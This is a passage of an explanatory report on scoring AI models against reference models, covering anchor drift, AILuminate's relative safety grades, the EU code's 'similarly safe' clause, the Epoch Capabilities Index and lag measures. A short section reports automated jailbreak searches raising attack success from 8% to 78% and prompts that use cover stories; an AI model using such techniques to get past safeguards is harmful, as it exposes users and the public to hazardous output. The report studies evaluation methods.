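|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 68 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| D | 34 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Models C and D have the same average on the old scale but different averages on the new one, so no single factor can convert old averages to new ones. Geometric means can be converted with a single factor, which takes both models from 0.57 to 0.42.

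Saved answers are enough to link an old anchor to a new one, since a judge can compare the two anchors' answers. If a model beats the old anchor on 60% of prompts, and the old anchor beats the new one on 25%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the model being scored would beat the new anchor on 33%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that real results don't follow such predictions exactly, so it is safer to have the judge compare every model's saved answers directly with the new anchor's.

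### One company's choices

When a company's model is the reference, the company's decisions about how a chatbot should behave become part of the standard. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 questions from public opinion polls to GPT-4. The March version chose an answer to 97.6% of them, and the June version to about 22%, often saying that it had no personal opinions. The two versions' responses differed on 79% of the questions, so the March version would have scored 21% if the June responses had been the answer key. People can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should give its opinion, but a model scored against GPT-4 would have had to follow OpenAI's change of policy to keep its score.

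The company also sells products that compete with many of the models under test. It decides when to release a stronger version, which lowers its rivals' ratios. It also decides which older versions stay available for checking past results. OpenAI recommends only its own newer models as replacements for the language models it has retired, so an evaluator who follows the recommendation still depends on OpenAI.

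A conflict of interest does not prove misconduct. In 2023 some users believed that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money, but the company denied it, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence for it in the study. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. But changes made for ordinary business reasons can still cause trouble for people who rely on a model as a standard.

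### Keeping an open-weight reference

An evaluator who stores an open-weight model's files has a reference that no company can update or withdraw. A checksum, a short code calculated from the files, lets others confirm that they have the same copy. Years later, evaluators can still run new prompts on the model and use it as a judge. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, uses open-weight models as its reference.

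Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed scores, however. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, through different hosting companies, and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short, either for no clear reason or because they allowed less text than they advertised. gpt-oss-120B has three levels of reasoning effort, but on Amazon's Bedrock service it performed the same at all three because the setting never reached it. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it would not do in its normal evaluations, so some of the variation would disappear in a more careful test.

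Running the model on one's own machines removes differences between hosts, but scores can still vary with the program that runs the model, the template that turns a conversation into the model's input, and, to a small degree, the way the work is divided among processors. An evaluator can store most of this software with the weights, and publish the reference's answers and score so that newcomers can test their own set-ups. A large model also needs expensive hardware. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take up about 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each, so even if the weights were available to everyone, in practice only people with a cluster of processors could run it.

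Storing an anchor also doesn't stop it from becoming too weak to rank new models. Llama 2 70B will give much the same answers in 2030 as it did in 2023, while the models compared with it will probably have improved.

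## Can a safety grade be relative to another model?

An outdated reference makes a capability ranking less informative, but a poor reference in a safety grade could let a harmful system pass. Two well-known schemes still judge safety by comparison. AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, compares how often a chatbot gives harmful answers with how often small open-weight models do. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lets a company skip some checks on a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

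### How AILuminate counts harmful answers

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the test, which has 12,000 official prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The hazards include violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and defamation. Three suppliers produced the prompts, which imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. One kind asks outright, and the other adds a cover story, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't prepare for them, and has a separate practice set of the same size.

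For six of the 12 hazards, including violent crime and self-harm, an answer violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses the harm. A chatbot may give general information about fraud, for example, but may not help someone commit it. The other six hazards each have their own rule, such as the one that counts medical, legal, financial or voting advice as a violation if it has no disclaimer, even if the advice is correct.

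A group of language models decides whether each answer is a violation. MLCommons trained some of them on answers that three people had each labelled. Ghosh and colleagues used a group because a single judge might favour its own developer's systems. They don't name the models, since a developer could use the same ones to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score. They also designed the group to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones.

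The grade depends on two numbers:

violation rate = violating answers / all answers

relative ratio = system's violation rate / reference's violation rate

A lower ratio is better. The table's last two columns show the violation rates each grade would allow with two hypothetical references.

| Grade | Rule | Reference violates on 10% | Reference violates on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference does | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
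| Very Good | Ratio below 0.5 | Up to 5% | Up to 1% |
| Good | Ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 | 5% to 15% | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Ratio above 1.5 | 15% to 30% | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Ratio above 3 | Over 30% | Over 6% |

A system that gives harmful answers to 4% of prompts would be graded Very Good against the first reference and Fair against the second. If the reference gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, a system could give 1,800 harmful answers to the 12,000 prompts and still be graded Good on the scale that MLCommons publishes online. The paper by Ghosh and colleagues puts a ratio of exactly 1.5 in Fair, so on its scale a Good system could give at most 1,799.

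The published grades show only that the reference's real violation rate was between 0.2% and 33%. Ghosh and colleagues left the results out of their paper because they might change, and the results table in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades without percentages. Of its 15 systems, four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The Very Good systems missed Excellent, so they gave violating responses to more than 0.1% of prompts. The reference violated at least twice as often, so its rate was above 0.2%. The Poor system, OLMo 7B, violated at least three times as often as the reference, so the reference's rate can't have been above 33%.

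MLCommons warns that a Good grade does not mean a system "is risk free". It also says that Good indicates risk no higher than the reference's. That description is too generous, because a Good system can have up to 50% more violations than the reference.

### The second-best small model sets the bar

MLCommons sets the reference using "accessible" systems, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores, which guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues wanted the grades to reflect what well-tuned, widely available systems can already do. They also wanted one overall grade that a non-technical buyer could act on.

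MLCommons used the worse of its two reference models' scores, which made a large difference. Google's Gemma 2 9B is small and open enough to qualify as a reference model, and it was graded Very Good, with less than half the reference's violations. It must therefore be the better of the two, and the other must violate at least twice as often. If MLCommons had used Gemma alone, every system's ratio of violations to the reference's would have at least doubled. The other reference model would have dropped from Good to Fair or worse, along with every system whose ratio is now 0.75 or more.

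MLCommons also takes the worse score separately for each hazard, so a system can be Good on every hazard and only Fair overall. Here is an invented example with two hazards:

| | First hazard | Second hazard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference model | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Second reference model | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Reference score | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Tested system | 8.4% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Relative ratio | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.96 |

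Judging errors also affect the grades. Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, but argue that the ratio removes much of the effect because the same judges assess the reference. That would be true if the judges inflated every violation rate by the same factor. False alarms instead add to the rate. If the judges catch every harmful answer but also flag 2% of harmless ones, then

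measured rate = true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate)

False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, which is in the middle of the Good range. If 2% of harmless answers are wrongly counted as harmful, a reference with a true rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 3.96%, and a system with a true rate of 6% would have a measured rate of 7.88%. The true ratio is 3, on the border of Poor, but the measured ratio is 1.99, which is Fair. A system that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured rate of 2% and a ratio of 0.51, which is only Good.

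Grades for single hazards are even less certain, because each is based on 1,000 prompts. If the reference has 10 violations and a system has 15, the ratio is 1.5, but sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 3.3, which covers the grades Good, Fair and Poor.

### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms made possible by the models' capabilities. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published on July 10, 2025, that companies can follow to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of the most advanced models on August 2,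 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) allows a developer to classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer may do this for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

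A reference model must normally have gone through the chapter's full risk assessment, and its developer must have found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office. Models on the market before the chapter was published are exempt from these requirements. In either case, there must be no other good reason to think the risk unacceptable, and the company relying on the reference model must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards.

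The knowledge requirement largely determines whose models a company can use as a reference. The chapter presumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It presumes the same about another company's model only if the company making the comparison has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. Anthropic could therefore compare a new Claude with an older one, but a start-up could not normally use Claude as its reference. An open-weight model would give the start-up the parameters, but not necessarily the other information it needs.

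The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark. These can be lightweight tests, but they must be state of the art.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

Lower benchmark scores count in a model's favour here because the chapter treats greater capability as a source of risk. The model has to pass on every benchmark, whereas in an average a low score on one could offset a high score on another. The rule needs some tolerance for chance, because on ten independent benchmarks a model exactly as capable as its reference would score higher on at least one 99.9% of the time. The chapter allows for a "negligible margin of error" and for small gains in ability that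 do not materially raise the risk. It also requires a wide safety margin to cover measurement error and gaps in what the developer knows. It doesn't quantify any of these, so the developer has to choose the numbers and defend them to the AI Office.

### What the developer can skip

A model that qualifies is exempt from several duties:

- The developer need not arrange an independent outside evaluation of the risk.
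- It need not give outside researchers free access to the model for that risk after release.
- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.
- It need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided that the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified.

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a model report justifying the comparison.

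In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the AI risk management advisory organisation SaferAI, explained the purpose of the clause using Anthropic's three sizes of model. He said that if the company shows that the largest model, Opus, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it can put most of its effort into Opus. The listed exemptions are narrower than that suggests, but the chapter also lets developers reuse earlier assessments that still apply and, in some cases, cover several models in one report.

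If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The chapter is less clear about whether a model that qualified by comparison can later serve as the reference for the next one. It might, if its assessment counts as "full" without the outside evaluation. Ten successive gains of 2% would then compound to about 22%, even if each was small enough to disregard. A developer could prevent this drift by comparing every new model with the original reference.

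A separate rule exempts a model from the chapter's cybersecurity requirements if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Someone who stole the weaker model would gain little, because a better one is free to download. The exemption applies whether or not the open-weight model is itself safe.

The Commission's page on the code still presents the July 2025 chapters. Official guidance in 2026 has covered other parts of the code. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who within a company should be responsible for managing risk. The AI Office has commented on another kind of comparison, found in the "marginal-risk" clauses of some companies' safety policies. These clauses cover cases where a company might advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system.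 At a meeting with signatories on July 17, 2026, the office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### Why not just set a fixed limit?

A fixed limit is easier to understand, but someone has to decide where to set it. AILuminate's 0.1% is a goal that no system in the published table reached, and it is not based on an estimate of how many people would be hurt. Ghosh and colleagues say that their list of hazards was not meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. With a ratio, a system only has to do about as well as others that anyone can use, so nobody has to decide how many harmful answers are tolerable.

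The ratio also lets the standard rise as models improve. If the reference's violation rate fell from 10% to 4%, a system that stayed at 10% would drop from Good to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time. Under their definition, adding new models can't raise the reference's violation rate as long as the old models stay in the comparison and the prompts and judges don't change. A developer therefore can't make the test easier by releasing a bad small model.

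The EU clause is mainly meant to save effort. Outside evaluators are scarce enough that the chapter has a separate exemption for companies that search for qualified evaluators without finding any. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Repeating that work for a smaller model with the same safeguards would use time that evaluators could spend on the most capable model.

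### When the reference is not safe enough

AILuminate sets no minimum standard for its reference, which affects every grade except Excellent. If even the best small models did badly on some hazard, a system that did equally badly would still be graded Good. If the reference gave violating responses to more than a third of the prompts, no system could be graded Poor, because three times the reference's rate would be over 100%.

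The EU chapter deals with this objection better, because the risk from a newly assessed reference model must first be acceptable in its own right. For each of the four main risks, developers must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one level the model has not reached, and explain how they use those levels to decide what is acceptable. A comparison with the reference then extends a judgment the developer has already made on other grounds.

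But each company sets its own levels. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that depend partly on the companies' own criteria and are hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds the same problem in evaluations of biological risk, where methods and baselines differ between companies. "Similarly safe" may therefore mean different things at different companies.

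The exception for older models is another weakness. A company could use a model from before July 2025 as its reference and skip the outside evaluation of the new one, so neither model would have had an outside evaluation under the code. The exception matters less as time passes, because a new model qualifies only if it doesn't score materially higher than the old one on any relevant benchmark.

### Equal scores, different dangers

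A comparison can also miss a flaw that both models have. Models make many of the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same company, and the EU clause encourages comparisons within a company. If Anthropic's staff overlooked a way to misuse Opus, they could easily overlook it in Haiku too. An outside evaluator might find it, but the clause removes the requirement to have one. The best protection is the outside evaluation of the reference model, if there was one. AILuminate's reference models can come from different developers, but this doesn't help if both are weak on the same hazard. Nor does any system lose marks for a danger that the prompts don't cover.

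Two systems with equal violation rates can also respond very differently to a determined attacker. Ghosh and colleagues report preliminary work by PRISM Eval, a company that automatically searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement, and techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others. AILuminate can't measure these differences because its prompts are fixed. MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark that compares each system's results under attack with its own results without an attack.

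AILuminate also counts every violation equally. A small model's instructions for making a weapon may be useless and a frontier model's might work, but each counts as one violation. In a pilot study with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open systems seemed "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the request. So a ratio of 1 between a small reference and a frontier model does not show that they are equally dangerous.

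The EU test has the opposite problem. Its benchmark comparison measures what a model can do, but two equally capable models may have very different safeguards. In AILuminate's results, Mistral's Ministral 8B was rated Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output. A capability test of the underlying model would give the same score with or without the filter. The chapter addresses this by requiring developers to compare safeguards as well as scores, but this requirement rules out only the differences a developer knows about.

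## Which scales avoid dependence on one model?

Any grade for safety or ability needs a standard, but that standard need not be a single model. An evaluator can estimate a common scale from many benchmarks, count how many rivals each model outscores, compare a model's work with a professional's, or measure how many months a model trails the leading models. Each method still depends on the evaluator's choices, such as which benchmarks to include or which professional to use.

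### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Schools can compare pupils who sat different exams, provided enough of them sat more than one, because the overlap shows which exam was harder. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did the same for language models. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every test. They gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

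score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current version of the scale, gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score

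1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%

WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of only 0.08, and the same model should score 59% on it.

Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. By the formula, its capability is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y is two units harder than X. A second model scores 50% on X but never took Y, and a third scores 50% on Y but never took X. Because the first model took both benchmarks, we can tell that the third is two units more capable than the second, although those two have no test in common.

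A fitting program adjusts each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope together until the predictions for all the scores are as close as possible to the actual results, so no single model has to link all the tests.

Epoch AI publishes the outcome as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before the fit, Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing and for known errors in the tests. It allows for an error rate of 43% in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so a score of 50% there would enter the fit as 50/57, or 88%.

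### Why 130 and 150 can't change the order

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore can't settle where zero is or how big a unit is, and somebody has to choose. Ho and colleagues chose a benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the finished index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If a is Sonnet's fitted capability and g is GPT-5's,

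ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − a) / (g − a)

The table applies this to some of Ho and colleagues' estimates, using the June 2024 version of Sonnet. The last column uses a different pair of fixed models.

| Model | Fitted capability | Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 | GPT-4 at 0, GPT-5 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150.0 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 0.87 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130.0 | 0.20 |
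| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 0.00 |

The models rank in the same order in every column. The difference in ECI between any two models is the difference in their capabilities multiplied by 20/(g − a), which is positive because GPT-5 is more capable than Sonnet. Epoch AI rescales once, after the fit has combined the benchmarks. Dividing by a reference model's scores, like the two-point rescaling that Reflection used for Beam, adjusts each benchmark separately and so changes its weight in the average. Sonnet and GPT-5 contribute scores to the fit, as the other 262 models do, but fixing their ECI values does not affect the order.

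Fixing two values affects the error bars. In Epoch AI's table of results, GPT-5 has exactly 150.00 and no interval, while Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.93 and an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. GPT-5's ability is also uncertain, but Epoch AI produces many plausible sets of capabilities and converts each set so that the two fixed models score 130 and 150, which moves the uncertainty about them into the other models' intervals. The effect grows with distance from the fixed models. If the true gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5% wider than estimated, and everything else were right, a model reported at 170 should be at 168.

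The fixed models can also be old without harming the scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 in October, nearly as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Sonnet. Win rates against a model that far behind would be nearly useless for ranking the leaders, but the index can still separate them using newer, harder benchmarks. Nobody needs to run GPT-5 again, since its stored scores are enough.

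The index depends instead on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Adding coding tests would therefore probably raise Claude's scores relative to Gemini's, and a single number can't show that the two have different strengths.

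The scores also come from mixed sources. Some are Epoch AI's own, and others come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. If a model has several results on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. It also says that values may shift slightly as new results arrive, even for models whose own data have not changed. These weaknesses are easier to investigate than those of a scale that divides every score by one commercial model's score, because an outsider can remove a benchmark and run the fit again.

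### Outscoring the rest of the pool

The mean win rate in HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, is the share of the other models that a model outscores on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. Unlike a win rate against an anchor, it doesn't involve a judge comparing answers.

In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues chose the mean win rate because their benchmarks used different measures, including exact matches and, for translation, a score based on overlapping phrases. Averaging such numbers makes little sense, whereas counting wins needs only the order of the models on each test. They acknowledged the drawback that a mean win rate "depends on the full set of models" in the comparison.

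That dependence can reverse a ranking. Take two models, A and B, and a newcomer, C:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| 2 | 65 | 61 | 38 |
| 3 | 81 | 77 | 55 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 | 44 | 66 | 58 |
| Mean win rate without C | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Mean win rate with C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Without C, A wins three tests out of five. Once C joins, A outscores both rivals on the first three tests and neither on the last two, so it stays at 0.60. B outscores one of its two rivals on the first three tests and both on the last two, which gives

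(3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.70

B now ranks first, though neither A's nor B's scores have changed. B moved up because C scored between them on the two tests where B had a wide lead. A weaker version of B would often score between them on those tests too, so a developer might move its best model past a rival just by entering smaller versions of it.

Round-robin tournaments can have a milder form of this problem. If the results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a model's estimated strength depends partly on which opponents it met.

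Plain averages give B 68.4 and A 62.4, with or without C. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) seems to have moved toward this approach, and reports a mean score on its newer HELM leaderboard for Arabic. Adding a model can't change another model's mean score, but averaging again combines measures that aren't comparable. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so it is unlikely to change much more.

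### Human work as the standard

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with human professionals, so its definition doesn't depend on any AI model. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's work. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

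A reader can understand 41.3% without having used any of these models. It means that the agent's work was good enough to replace the professional's on about two projects in five. The standard also doesn't change, because nobody can update or retire a file that a freelancer has already delivered.

The index still uses the professional's work as a reference, and in October 2025 that work won so often that the index could barely separate the agents. A score of 100% also doesn't mean parity with people. If a second, equally skilled professional did the same projects and judges called 20% of the pairs equal, the second would match or beat the first on 20 + 80/2 = 60% of them.

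"Human level" also depends heavily on which humans the evaluator picks. Mantell and Stewart reported results for Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games, while top human players win an estimated 85%, so Astra's normalised score is 0.20. Normalised against casual players, its score would be higher, perhaps above 1. The raw win rate needs no human reference, but it still depends on the difficulty someone chooses. On the basic setting, Astra won 98% of its games.

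Professionals make mistakes and work within budgets, so a model can match a rushed piece of work without being good at the job. Judges can also be wrong, as crowd workers were when they overrated models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

People also disagree about what they want, and a single human score can hide this. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) gives an example with six models, a to f. If 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse, a wins 60% of its votes against every rival. The Bradley–Terry model then puts a, b and c on top, although these are the three models that 40% of users like least. The paper also constructs a second population in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same percentages for every pair of models, so an evaluator can't tell from the votes alone which population is voting.

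Human time is another possible unit. The research group METR estimates each model's time horizon: how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted these horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In their fit, one extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. With 0.84 units between Sonnet and GPT-5, a doubling of the horizon takes

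(ln 2 / 3.69) × (20 / 0.84) ≈ 4.5 ECI points

This is close to the 5 points that Epoch AI suggested when it launched the index. It gives an abstract score a practical meaning, but the result again depends on which people are timed, because someone who knows a piece of software may fix it in a fraction of the time a newcomer needs.

### Months behind the leaders

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, expressed the gap as a length of time. His scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, the same family of methods as the ECI. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high, and counts the days since then:

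| Open-weight model | Score | First proprietary model to reach it | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in 29 days, although neither Kimi nor Claude Fable 5.1 changed. It will keep growing by a day each day, and so will the lag for open-weight models as a group until someone releases a better open-weight model.

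The lag has an advantage over a ratio: it depends only on release dates and the order of the scores, not on where the scale puts its zero. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, and Kimi's score is 0.92 of that, but this ratio would change if the zero moved.

Two models can also have a score ratio near 1 even if one came out long after the other. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models by setting the best result of each era to 100 and averaging four benchmarks. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, a ratio of 0.99, but DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o.

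A small difference in score can change a model's lag a lot, because frontier scores rise in steps. Suppose proprietary models reached 330 on June 1 and 360 on September 1. On December 1, an open-weight model with a score of 330 is 183 days behind, but one with a score of 331 is only 91 days behind, because no proprietary model reached 331 until September. The one-point difference that halves the lag is well within the noise of most benchmarks.

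A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 ECI points. That suggests frontier progress of about 2 points a month. In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated progress at 0.55 capability units a year, or about 13 ECI points. At that pace, the same 8-point gap would have been a lag of more than seven months. Open-weight developers can therefore appear to be catching up when the gap is measured in months, even if the gap in ability hasn't narrowed.

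Knowing the rate of progress lets an evaluator convert a lag into a ratio. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. The time horizons of closed models were doubling every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long as open ones could.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the ECI made from cybersecurity benchmarks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart list the closed models on either side of it as GPT-5.4 (March), which scored 157, and GPT-5.5 (April), which scored 162. Counting from those months to October gives the six to seven months in Barry's title.

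Timing explains part of the difference from Raschka's three months. Barry's comparison came out in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, so the two calculations cover different open-weight models. They also use different tests, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. The focus on cybersecurity probably matters too, because Epoch AI's general index, built in much the same way, gave four months. That comparison is approximate, since the four months is an average over most of a year and the cybersecurity figure is for one date.

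The choice between public and private tests can matter as much as the field. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public data and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for tests they can see. Epoch AI cites some evidence for this and says its own index may understate the gap as a result. The private benchmarks may also test skills at which open models are weaker.

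Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His three-month figure is a good estimate of how soon a capability on sale today becomes free to download. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between Ergo and Opus 5.5, who needs to know which tasks each can do.

### What to report

Readers can move between these scales if the evaluator publishes enough detail. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is a good example. It gives its index a version number, lists each test's weight, number of questions and number of repeats, and names its judges and their reasoning effort. It also gives the formula for converting Elo ratings on Briefcase, its test of office work, into index points: (rating − 500)/2000. This formula would convert the ratings in Amazon's table, 1615 for Ergo and 1797 for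 Opus 5.5, to 0.56 and 0.65. The ratio of Ergo's score to Opus's would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, and a reader with the original ratings could see that only the formula caused the drop.

A relative score should come with four things:

- Raw scores for every model on every benchmark, including the reference, and the number of tasks. With these, anyone can work out a different ratio, a geometric mean or a mean win rate. A lag also needs the release dates behind it.
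- The exact version and settings of each model and judge, including reasoning effort, scaffold and number of attempts. For a mean win rate, the evaluator should list every model in the pool, and for a fitted scale, the date of the fit.
- An error range that includes the noise in the reference's own score. On a fitted scale, readers need to know which models have fixed values, so that they don't mistake a missing interval for certainty. For a lag, the evaluator can recalculate it with the model's score at each end of its range.
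- The same result under a second reference, such as another company's model. For a comparison with human work, the second reference could be another professional, and for a fitted scale it could be a new fit that leaves out one group of benchmarks. If the order of the models changes, the evaluator should publish both orders.
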